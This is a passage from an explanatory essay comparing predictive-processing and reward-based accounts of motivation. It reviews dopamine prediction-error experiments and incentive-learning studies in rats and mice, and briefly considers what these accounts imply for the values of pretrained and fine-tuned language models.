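Some programs learn their preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes learning them from an expert's demonstrations or from the agent's own past experience. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the standard way to learn from experience amounts to counting how often each one occurs, so the agent may come to prefer whichever outcomes it has seen most often. This resembles some human habits and tastes, but it is a poor model of hunger. Other programs reuse reward functions written for reinforcement learning, so their preferences are still rewards.

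### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act require at least partly different algorithms, even if one equation covers both, because in brains as in language models a failed prediction, unlike a failed action, comes with the right answer. In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) gives an example of how little one can learn from a failed action. A parent who offers a fussy toddler kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite gets only a "no" each time and may need many attempts.

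In the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes connects this with wishful thinking. He would like to find a wad of cash in his wallet, but he does not keep opening it expecting to find one. In his view, people mostly avoid this mistake because the brain uses sensory errors to correct its world model and does not adjust the model to raise reward. A brain that stored wishes and expectations together would find the mistake harder to avoid.

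Byrnes also argues that the free energy principle is a tautology that does not help anyone understand the brain. One can describe a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and switching on the heater to make the prediction true. But an engineer working out what happens if the spring gets sticky will treat the thermostat as an ordinary feedback device. A computer that forecasts the weather predicts in a much fuller sense, because it produces a signal now that is designed to match a later one. Byrnes thinks using "prediction" for both obscures what is special about the cortex. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that the basic papers on the principle are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". If a brain only behaves as if it predicts, the principle does not show that it stores its preferences as predictions.

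Defenders of the principle reply that its generality is not a fault. One commenter compared it to Hamiltonian mechanics, which is useful even though it applies to atoms and stars alike. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) finds none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong, though its author considers active inference doomed as a general theory of agency, much as Newtonian mechanics was as a theory of physics. Byrnes asked for a concrete claim about how the brain works that is easier to see with the principle than without it. That seems a fair test, and the link between reward and preference fails it, because the link shows only that the two descriptions lead to the same choices.

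### The debate by the end of 2025

Philosophers have kept looking for versions of the strong claim that survive these objections. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) starts from the idea that the brain prioritizes some predictions over others, and that these are the ones that motivate. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised June 2025) defends the free energy principle against the charge that its users confuse a model with the thing it models.

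Builders of active inference programs face the more practical problem of specifying preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (December 2025) covers hard goals, soft goals and goal shaping, which means guiding a learner through intermediate targets. Designers of reward functions face these problems too. Active inference and reward design therefore now differ little in practice, and the main remaining dispute is whether preferences in the brain are physically separate from other predictions and learn by different rules.

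### What this means for a model that has had no reward

If reward is a separate signal, a language model that has only been pretrained has a world model but no values of its own. It can describe in great detail what people want, as the chemist in the earlier example can describe salt.

Reward could instead be a fixed part of the predictions. In an active inference program, the designer usually fixes that part by specifying the agent's preferences. Pretraining has no equivalent step, since the next document can correct any prediction the model makes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes an agent without preferences, which minimizes free energy just by fitting its model to its surroundings. A pretrained model is much like this agent. It predicts a death at the end of a tragedy and a wedding at the end of a comedy, and shows no sign of trying to turn one into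 the other. On this reading, too, it has no values, at least until fine-tuning makes some of its predictions hard to revise.

Only the strongest version of this view, in which any sufficiently confident prediction can motivate, implies that a pretrained model is already an agent. During pretraining, the model cannot alter the document, so it can reduce its errors only by predicting better and gets no practice at making text more predictable. It can affect what it predicts only when it generates text, because each word it produces becomes part of the text it goes on to predict. Pretrained models do sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over, much as an agent that minimizes prediction error might stay in a dark room where nothing surprises it. But this repetition happens most when the software always picks the likeliest next word, so it is only weak evidence that the model prefers predictable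 text.

The two readings also differ about what fine-tuning adds. If preferences are biased predictions, they should affect what a model predicts as well as what it does. The coin experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this idea, since the fine-tuned model predicted heads when heads led to a harmless request. But a separate preference could also have biased the model's predictions, as happens in human wishful thinking. Researchers could test this by training the model on many reports of coins that landed tails, until its forecasts were accurate again. If the preference and the forecast were the same thing, the model should then also avoid harmful requests less strongly. If it still avoided them just as strongly, the preference was probably stored separately from the forecast.

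## What dopamine signals, and whether it teaches only value

Byrnes, the shard theorists and Millidge all assume that the brain has a signal for how much better or worse things went than expected, and the usual candidate is dopamine. In the simplest version of their account, dopamine carries a single number that changes what an animal values, while the cortex separately learns how the world works by predicting its input. Experiments since the 1990s strongly support the link between dopamine and reward, but other parts of the account have become harder to defend.

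### The monkey recordings

*Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, an article in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw a flash of light and then got a bit of apple or juice. At first the neurons did not respond to the light but fired faster when the juice came. After training, they fired in a burst at the light but not at the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped.

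Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this pattern with temporal-difference learning, since the responses match the errors in the earlier juice example. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons responded this way. Computer scientists had already used the same algorithm to train a program to play backgammon, and now it seemed to describe a type of brain cell too. Other teams later found the same pattern in rodents.

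The dopamine signal also depends on what the animal currently wants. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sugar water and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just had, and in rats that had eaten the food, it rose for the sugar water. When the rats were hungry again, the original pattern returned. A fixed connection from taste to dopamine could not produce this, so some part of the brain must first combine the taste with the state of the body. Byrnes attributes this to the innate reward circuits.

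### Testing for cause

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. To test this, researchers needed to control dopamine neurons within a fraction of a second and without affecting neighbouring cells. Optogenetics made this possible. Researchers give the chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch the neurons on or off with light from an optical fibre.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used a procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that one cue leads to sugar. The experimenter then presents a second cue together with the first, followed by the same sugar. Rats normally learn little about the second cue, because the first one already predicts the sugar and the error is 1 − 1 = 0. The researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, to imitate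 a positive error. When the second cue later came on by itself, the rats looked for sugar, as if the sugar had surprised them during the earlier pairing. In a separate test, stimulation when sugar should have come slowed the loss of a learned response.

The blocking result shows that a burst at the right moment is enough to make an animal learn. It cannot show whether the stimulation imitated the error or added to the reward, because a larger helping of sugar would also have produced a positive error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the same effect in monkeys. One picture led to juice, and another led to the same juice plus stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second picture, and their dopamine neurons came to respond to it more strongly.

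In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, researchers switched dopamine neurons on or off while mice made choices based on what they saw. Learning depended on the neurons' activity at the outcome, which signalled a prediction error, but not on their activity when the picture appeared, which signalled how much reward the mouse expected.

### A theory in which the brain looks back

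Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the standard theory has the direction of learning wrong. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he gives the example of someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back over the day, identifies the restaurant as the likely cause, and avoids it from then on. He proposes that animals generally learn this way, with dopamine signaling that something meaningful has just happened and the brain then searching its memory for what came before.

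Huijeong Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues published a mathematical version in 2022, which they call adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It stores how often a cue comes before a reward, not how often a reward follows the cue. The two can be very different. Suppose that an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each of them right after a tone. Every reward had a tone before it, so the backward association is 1, but only a tenth of the tones led to a reward. The animal can convert one into the other with Bayes' rule:

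chance of reward after a tone = chance of a tone before a reward × (number of rewards ÷ number of tones)

which gives 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

The theory also avoids a demand that Namboodiri considers unrealistic. In the original temporal-difference model, the brain has to track the time since every cue that might turn out to predict a reward. In this theory, the brain looks back only after meaningful events, so it has much less to track.

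Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories in 11 experiments, and theirs made the better predictions each time. In one, mice repeatedly got sugar without warning. The dopamine response to the sugar grew with repetition, as the new model predicts, whereas the classic model predicts that it will shrink. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist, told The Transmitter that his team had repeated these tests and could explain most of the data with other versions of the standard theory. Namboodiri accepted the point but replied that no single version explains everything. He argued that the theory is very hard to refute if researchers can switch versions from one experiment to the next.

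### Extra water, with and without a warning

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the theories against each other. They taught 30 mice that one odour led to water 75% of the time and another never did. Some trials had neither odour nor water. For one group, the researchers then gave water without any odour on most of these blank trials. Another group got the same extra water, but always after a third odour. The original odour still led to water 75% of the time in both groups.

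Mice that got the free water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a third odour came before the extra water, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell by less.

The backward-looking theory does not easily explain this result. In both groups, the original odour came before only half of the rewards, so its association with reward should have weakened equally. Qian and colleagues ran the model with about 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference.

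Temporal-difference learning can explain it, because the wait before the odour can also have a value. If the original odour has a value of 0.75 and the wait before it has a value of 0.1, the error when the odour arrives is the difference, 0.65. If free water may come at any time, the wait becomes more valuable, perhaps 0.4, and the error falls to 0.35. If an odour always announces the extra water, the water is still a few seconds away during the wait, so discounting keeps the value of the wait lower, at perhaps 0.2, and the error is 0.55.

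However, the simplest version of temporal-difference learning fails here, because it gives the wait no value and so predicts no change in either group. Qian and colleagues had to assume that the mice track how likely the next trial is to begin. They found some support for this in the free-water group, where mice stopped licking after the odour that never led to water and then gradually started again. Small neural networks trained only to predict the value of simulated odours and water also came to track something like their position in the task, although nobody had designed them to. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary, supported Qian and colleagues' explanation. If they are right, the error signal depends on the world model, since the same odour followed by the same water produces a different burst in an animal with different expectations about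 the wait.

### The reply about similar cues

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that mice may treat two odours that both lead to water as partly the same. If a third odour comes before the extra water, every reward still follows an odour, and this shared association would protect the original one. Free water breaks the pattern because no odour comes before it. Mice in Qian's experiment learned about the third odour unusually fast, which suggests that they generalized from the first.

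The reply is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory after the fact, which is what Namboodiri criticizes in the standard theory. A new experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence because it tests a prediction that few people would make without the theory. When a cue stops leading to reward, animals stop responding to it, but they usually relearn the response within a few trials once the reward returns, so the old memory must have survived. On the backward-looking theory, it survives because the brain updates the association only when a reward arrives, and none did. Rewards that come *without* the cue should therefore erase the memory.

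Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar half of the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without sugar, until they stopped licking for it. A second group also heard the first tone without sugar, but between those trials they kept getting sugar after the second tone. The researchers later stopped rewarding both tones and then started again. The first group relearned the first tone within a few trials. The second group took as long as they had originally, and 40% of them never relearned it.

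The usual explanation for surviving memories is that an animal decides it has entered a new situation and stores the old memory separately, which protects it from later learning. To test this, the researchers let the mice stop responding to the first tone before giving them sugar after the second tone, in separate sessions on later days. If the old memory was already protected, the later sugar should not have affected it, but these mice were slow to relearn too. In another group, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons whenever sugar followed the second tone, and the memory of the first tone survived. Rewards therefore seem to change associations with absent cues, and dopamine seems to be necessary for this. The network model that Qian and colleagues favour did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

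So each theory explains an experiment that the other, in its published form, does not.

### Rare rewards that teach more

A finding by the same laboratory makes the dispute important for sparse reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and gave them a drop of sugar water about a second later. Some mice waited one minute between trials and others waited ten, so in about an hour of training a day, the first group got 50 rewards and the second got 6.

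Common sense suggests that the mice with 50 rewards would learn faster. They needed 94 trials on average before they licked reliably at the tone, whereas the others needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so removing nine out of ten rewards had no measurable effect on how long learning took. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in one group and 3.6 in the other. Mice with other intervals fit the same rule, until the wait reached an hour:

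| Wait between trials | Average trials to learn | Wait × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50, so the advantage of long waits did not come from having fewer rewards in a day. It did not come from hearing fewer sounds either, because adding other tones to the long waits did not slow learning much. When half of the rewards were left out, with a minute between tones, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94. The time between rewards therefore seems to matter, rather than the time between tones.

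The backward-looking theory predicts this rule because it updates associations only when a reward arrives and has to make each update larger when updates are rarer. Nothing in standard temporal-difference learning implies it. Burke and colleagues brought that model fairly close to the data by adjusting its learning rate to the time between rewards, but they consider the adjustment arbitrary. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers a third account, in which learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come. Burke and colleagues argue that such theories wrongly predict no benefit from leaving out half of the rewards.

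Reward can be sparse because it is rare or because it carries little information. Only rarity changed for the mice, and their brains made up for it almost completely. Credit assignment was about as easy as it can be, with one tone, one kind of reward and a delay of about a second. A student who gets a single mark for a long essay can't tell from it which paragraph was weak, and nothing in this experiment suggests that waiting longer for the mark would help. Rare rewards can leave behaviour weaker even when learning is fast. Mice that got sugar after only half of the tones ended up licking less than half as much as those that always got it.

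The result also weakens arguments that compare numbers of rewards, such as Byrnes's argument about the defiant child. If people learn as these mice did, 3,000 rewards a day for defiance would teach far less than a thousand times as much as a few instances of praise. The rule seems to apply to each kind of reward separately, since free chocolate milk during the long waits only slightly slowed the mice's learning about the sugar. By contrast, the learning rate in the policy-gradient rule for training neural networks does not depend on how long ago the last reward came.

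### A circuit that could compute the error

If the brain uses temporal-difference learning, some circuit has to subtract the old value estimate from the new one. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) propose such a circuit in mice. It connects dopamine neurons with D1 neurons, which are cells in the striatum that carry the D1 dopamine receptor.

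The researchers first replaced natural reward with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the striatum. As the mice learned that an odour led to stimulation, the D1 neurons changed their activity and the dopamine neurons began to behave as the theory predicts. The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in mice that had not learned the task, and the dopamine neurons responded with a quick burst followed by a delayed drop.

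This sequence of a burst and a delayed drop can perform the subtraction. Suppose that D1 activity represents value and rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The burst reflects the new 0.7 while the drop still reflects the old 0.2, which leaves about 0.5. If D1 activity then stays at 0.7, the two effects nearly cancel. If it falls, the drop is larger than the burst and dopamine activity dips. The relative sizes of the burst and the drop would set the discount, which determines how much an animal cares about later reward.

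The response was there before any training on the task, so Campbell and colleagues conclude that the computation is built in. This fits the idea that a genome can specify how to learn values without specifying what to value, because the same subtraction works whether the D1 neurons are responding to an odour or to the thought of a friend.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports outside reactions to the study. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, thought the work strengthened the standard theory. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wanted evidence that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices, since the study measured facial expressions. Namboodiri replied that his theory is still possible because it also compares a present state with a previous one. Daw added that nobody yet knows how the brain determines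 a reward's value in the first place.

### Whether dopamine also teaches facts

Researchers use sensory preconditioning to test whether dopamine helps animals learn about neutral events as well as events that lead to reward. A rat hears a tone followed by a click, with no reward, and its behaviour does not change. Later the rat hears the click without the tone, and then gets food. If the rat then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have learned earlier that the tone leads to the click.

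Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, combined this procedure with blocking. Once a rat has learned that one neutral cue leads to another, it learns little about an extra cue presented alongside the first, because the second cue is already expected. When Sharpe and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at that point, the rats learned to associate the extra cue with the one that followed. Suppressing the same neurons during the transition between neutral cues prevented normal learning. No reward was present in this phase, so dopamine should have no role in it under the standard theory.

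*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that tested whether the stimulation itself acted as a reward and made the extra cue attractive, as a defender of the standard theory could argue. In all three, the rats linked the cues that came before the stimulation to whatever event came next, whether or not it was a reward, and the cues gained no value of their own. This also suggests another reading of the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which the rats learned that the second cue leads to sugar and acted on it because they wanted sugar.

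Dopamine neurons may also signal what an animal got wrong. A rat that expects vanilla milk and gets chocolate milk it likes just as much has mispredicted the flavor but not the value. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons carries information about such errors, even though a single neuron's firing rate may not. After reviewing this and related work in rats and humans, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, conclude that dopamine bursts signal much more than value.

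Schoenbaum's laboratory produced much of the evidence, so results from elsewhere are especially useful. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors, presented pairs of neutral cues, and then paired one cue with a mild shock. The drugs weakened the rats' learning about the neutral pairs. But the drugs act on the whole brain for a long time, so this result does not show that brief bursts of dopamine cause this learning. None of these experiments shows that predictive learning in general needs dopamine.

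### Signals for threats and movements

Dopamine neurons also differ from one another more than early recordings suggested. When mice explored a virtual maze, some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues, some to movement and some to features of the task. Daw and his colleagues suggest that each neuron computes a prediction error from the limited input it gets, and that together the neurons approximate a full reward prediction error.

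Dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum is a clearer exception. In some experiments it responded to threats but not to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can also signal an action prediction error, the difference between the movement an animal makes and the one expected in that situation. If a mouse turns left whenever it hears a certain sound, this signal strengthens the link between the sound and turning left, whether or not the turn is rewarded. The mouse still needs reward to learn the correct turn at first, but repetition can then help maintain the habit.

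Shard theory has no obvious place for such a signal, since a habit that strengthens through repetition could outlast the reward that started it. But such a habit is a behavioural tendency, like that of the man who turns on radios, and need not involve wanting anything.

### Confidence and performance

The active inference view that dopamine signals confidence can explain the monkey recordings, because a light that reliably leads to juice should make a monkey more confident of getting juice. It explains the blocking experiment less easily, because the burst changed how rats behaved long after it had ended. To explain that, a defender has to add that confidence also affects how much an animal learns, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from one in which dopamine is a teaching signal.

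In the mouse study that separated pictures from outcomes, dopamine reflected both the size of the reward and how sure the mice were of what they had seen. But a mouse that is unsure of what it saw also has less reason to expect a reward, so its confidence may have affected dopamine only by changing its value estimate.

Dopamine may affect what an animal does right away, as well as what it learns. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from Qian's experiment and several others. Mice licked more on trials when the odour produced a larger dopamine response, even after they had fully learned the task. They also tended to lick more just after spontaneous peaks in dopamine between trials, except in the group whose extra water came with an odour.

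Such correlations could arise because an alert mouse both licks more and has more active dopamine neurons. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from an earlier experiment that suppressed dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials. The mice licked less on those trials, which slow learning cannot explain. Stimulating the neurons had no such effect on licking when the cue had never led to reward, so dopamine seems to amplify a response that the animal has already learned. Hennig and colleagues claim only that this role exists alongside learning, not that it is more important.

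Their finding complicates much of the other research, because experimenters often use licking to measure how much an animal values a cue. In Qian's experiment, the original odour was still worth as much to mice that got free water, yet they licked less for it. They may have valued the odour just as highly and responded less because it was a smaller improvement on the wait.

### How much of the simple picture survives

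Dopamine probably doesn't broadcast one number to the whole brain, since it carries separate signals for threats and movements. This is a problem for the simplest reward-based views but not for Byrnes, who proposes hundreds of predictors, each with its own target. If anything, the variety of dopamine neurons makes his account more plausible, though no one has matched particular neurons to the predictors he describes.

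The findings about neutral cues are a more serious problem because they weaken Byrnes's separation between learning facts and learning values. If a dopamine burst can make a rat learn that one neutral cue leads to another, then a surprising reward might also change what an animal knows about the events around it. This seems to strengthen Kulveit's objection that reward has shaped the world model from the start, but how much depends on whether natural bursts teach such links as often as artificial ones can, which is still unknown.

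An unexpected reward can make an arbitrary tone or smell influence what an animal does, and dopamine at the moment of reward is part of how that happens. This holds whether the brain predicts forwards or looks back for causes, so the dispute between the two theories of learning matters less here than its intensity suggests. In both theories, something outside the learning process must also make sugar count as a reward or a meaningful event. These experiments don't test that part of Byrnes's account, because the researchers supplied the reward themselves, as water, sugar or a pulse of light.

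## How a learned concept gains or changes its value in animals

In most of the dopamine experiments, researchers used a reward that the animal wanted throughout, such as water for a thirsty mouse. In other experiments, researchers change what the animal needs after it has learned what a cue or lever leads to. If its behaviour changes before it has tasted anything in the new state, past reward can't be the only source of value. Two well-known experiments of this kind, both with rats, seem to contradict each other.

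### Rats that suddenly craved salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall as a sound played. After eight seconds the lever withdrew, and a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats find it disgusting. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

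The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without squirting anything. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but did not change their behaviour towards the other two levers. While the salt lever was out, over 80% of the rats stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when something tastes good. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt water in the meantime.

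Temporal-difference learning alone cannot produce this result. Suppose training had lowered the lever's value estimate to −1. The estimate is still −1 when the lever first appears in the new state, so the rat should stay away. If no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the estimate rises towards 0 but never above it. A rat that learned only this way might slowly become indifferent to the lever but would not become eager to approach it.

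A general boost to motivation does not explain the result either. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the state of the body rescales a cue's learned value. In one version, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor that depends on the body's state. This factor is normally 1, which adds nothing. If craving salt raises it to 20, the brain adds about 3, and the salt lever's value goes from −1 to 2. But adding 3 to every lever would also make the useless one attractive, and the rats went on ignoring it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, concluded that the rats must have learned that the salt lever leads to *salt*, not just to something bad.

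The dopamine response to salt depends on what the animal currently needs, as did the response to food and sugar water in the earlier experiment by Papageorgiou and colleagues. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), a salty taste reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level, but after salt depletion the same taste produced a larger peak than sugar did. In Robinson and Berridge's study, a marker of recent activity rose by more than 450% in a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons when salt-craving rats saw the salt lever, before they had tasted any salt. Craving alone produced no significant rise there. Similarly, Robke, Arbab and colleagues found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024) that a food cue triggered less dopamine release once rats had eaten their fill, without any new pairing of the cue and the food.

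### Thirsty rats that did not favour sugar water

In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague, Dawson, trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought sugar water and the other brought food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and the chain, so that the rats could learn nothing new from using them. Unlike dry pellets, sugar water relieves thirst, but only rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty favoured the action that had brought sugar water. Dickinson and Dawson called this process incentive learning, and Dickinson later developed the theory with Bernard Balleine.

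The same thing happens when a need becomes weaker. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink, half while thirsty and half while not. All the rats learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. The researchers then disconnected the lever and tested half of each group when they were not thirsty.

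| State when first tasting the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group reliably differed from the others. Rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty worked for it as hard when they were no longer thirsty as thirsty rats did. In a second experiment, rats learned to get one drink with a lever and another with a chain. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action for the drink they had previously tasted while not thirsty. They had tasted it in a different cage with no lever or chain, so what they learned there could only affect the right action through a link between the action and its drink.

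In an earlier study, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach food pellets. Balleine had noticed that when the rats' hunger changed, they immediately changed how often they opened the flap but not how often they pressed the lever. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing but rarely opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened it.

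The flap may have smelled of food. *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) describes a later experiment that replaced the flap with a second action, so hungry rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get a pellet. Full rats performed the first action as often as hungry rats did, but the second much less often. Full rats that had already eaten some pellets while full, with neither action available, also performed the first action less often.

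### Two ways a need can change behaviour

Byrnes proposes an explanation for both results in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In his theory, innate circuits judge a thought using a learned value estimate and learned forecasts of bodily signals, such as a salty taste. A new need can change behaviour through the value estimate if the animal has learned from experience, for example, that sugar water is good when it is thirsty. A new need can also make the innate circuits respond differently to the same bodily forecasts.

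Byrnes thinks an innate rule of this kind explains the salt experiment. The lever made the animals expect salt, as before, but the rule makes imminent salt good for an animal that lacks it. Natural selection would favor such a rule, since salt deficiency can be fatal and an animal might not survive long enough to learn it.

Rats presumably also have an innate rule that drinking is good when thirsty, and these rats had learned that the lever led to a drink. Byrnes suggests that they never combined the two because bodily forecasts fade after a few seconds or a few intervening steps, whereas value estimates reach much further back. Suppose, for illustration, that a bodily forecast halved with each second of delay and a value estimate lost only 5%. Four seconds before the drink, the forecast would be at 6% of its full strength and the value estimate at 81%. The salt arrived the instant the lever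 withdrew, but to get the sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open the flap. Opening the flap came right before the reward, which would explain why that action adjusted at once.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he took a bite. On Byrnes's account, the distant prospect of watermelon still had a high value estimate but was too remote to produce a forecast of nausea. In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was oversimplified. After that bite, even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson's stomach churn, so some bodily forecasts must respond to more distant prospects, at least in people.

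It is also hard to be sure that an animal has never experienced a particular need. Byrnes points out that laboratory rats may sometimes run slightly short of salt and eat feed that tastes slightly salty. If so, ordinary value estimates might have generalized from those meals to the salt lever, although he considers this less likely. A similar problem arose with the sugar-water experiment. When another team used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats favoured it immediately. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives.

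### The alternative from Dayan and Berridge

Dayan and Berridge agree that the salt lever predicted more than a value. In their account, the lever made the rat expect a salty taste, and the rat's brain then worked out what that taste would be worth in the rat's current state. They call this "model-based" because it uses knowledge of what leads to what. Byrnes objects that the term covers two very different things: a world model that the cortex learns and a rule that the genome builds in.

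The best evidence comes from rats whose neocortex had been removed. When these rats became short of salt, they still changed their response to a cue they had learned to associate with it. Dayan and Berridge accept that the cortex is not necessary for this change, which fits well with the idea that an innate circuit produces it. But Byrnes's predictors get most of their input from the cortex, so in these rats the predictors must have detected the cue some other way.

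The two accounts differ more over the sugar water. Dayan and Berridge discuss a suggestion that thirsty rats work out that sugar water is now worth more, but that the rats are unsure of this because the state is new to them. A stored habit isn't subject to that doubt, so it controls what they do until they drink some sugar water while thirsty. A rat might have less doubt about a cue like the salt lever, because it doesn't have to judge whether its own action causes the outcome. Dayan and Berridge also suggest that long training can lead an animal to expect something juicy and pleasant rather than watermelon in particular. A change in the value of watermelon would then have little effect until the animal tasted it again. This explanation fits Dickinson's walk to the stalls about as well as Byrnes's does.

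*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes a simpler system, which stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights it by current need. Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, the lever goes from repulsive to attractive without planning or new learning. The model also explains why the dopamine response to a cue falls on the first trial after the reward it predicts loses value. But an animal with this system should apparently favour sugar water as soon as it is thirsty, so the model explains the salt result better than the sugar-water result.

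Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the delays. If salt arrived several seconds after the lever withdrew, and rats still learned to dread the lever, Byrnes's account implies that craving salt would do much less to make the lever attractive. If what matters is whether the rat has to act, the delay should make little difference. Researchers could also give rats a lever that squirts sugar water directly into their mouths when pressed. Byrnes's account implies that newly thirsty rats would favour that lever at once. The flap experiments can't settle this, because Dickinson and Balleine think that the last action before food depends mainly on the same kind of learning as the salt cue. As another test, Dayan and Berridge propose disrupting the signals from the prefrontal cortex to the midbrain dopamine neurons to see whether salt-craving rats still rush to the lever.

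Any such test would have to measure more than how eagerly a rat presses, because a craving can make an animal more active without making it pursue what it craves. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt-water door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the others, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers made the rats crave salt, both groups increased their pressing by the same amount, although pressing had brought salt water to only one group. Byrnes suggests that simply being in the cage produced a weak forecast of salt, and that the rats' general excitement led them to do the most obvious thing available, which was to press the lever.

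### Value that travels along predictions

Sensory preconditioning tests more cleanly whether a concept has to come before reward to gain value. In the tone-and-click procedure described earlier, the rat looks for food when it hears the tone, even though only the click was ever followed by food.

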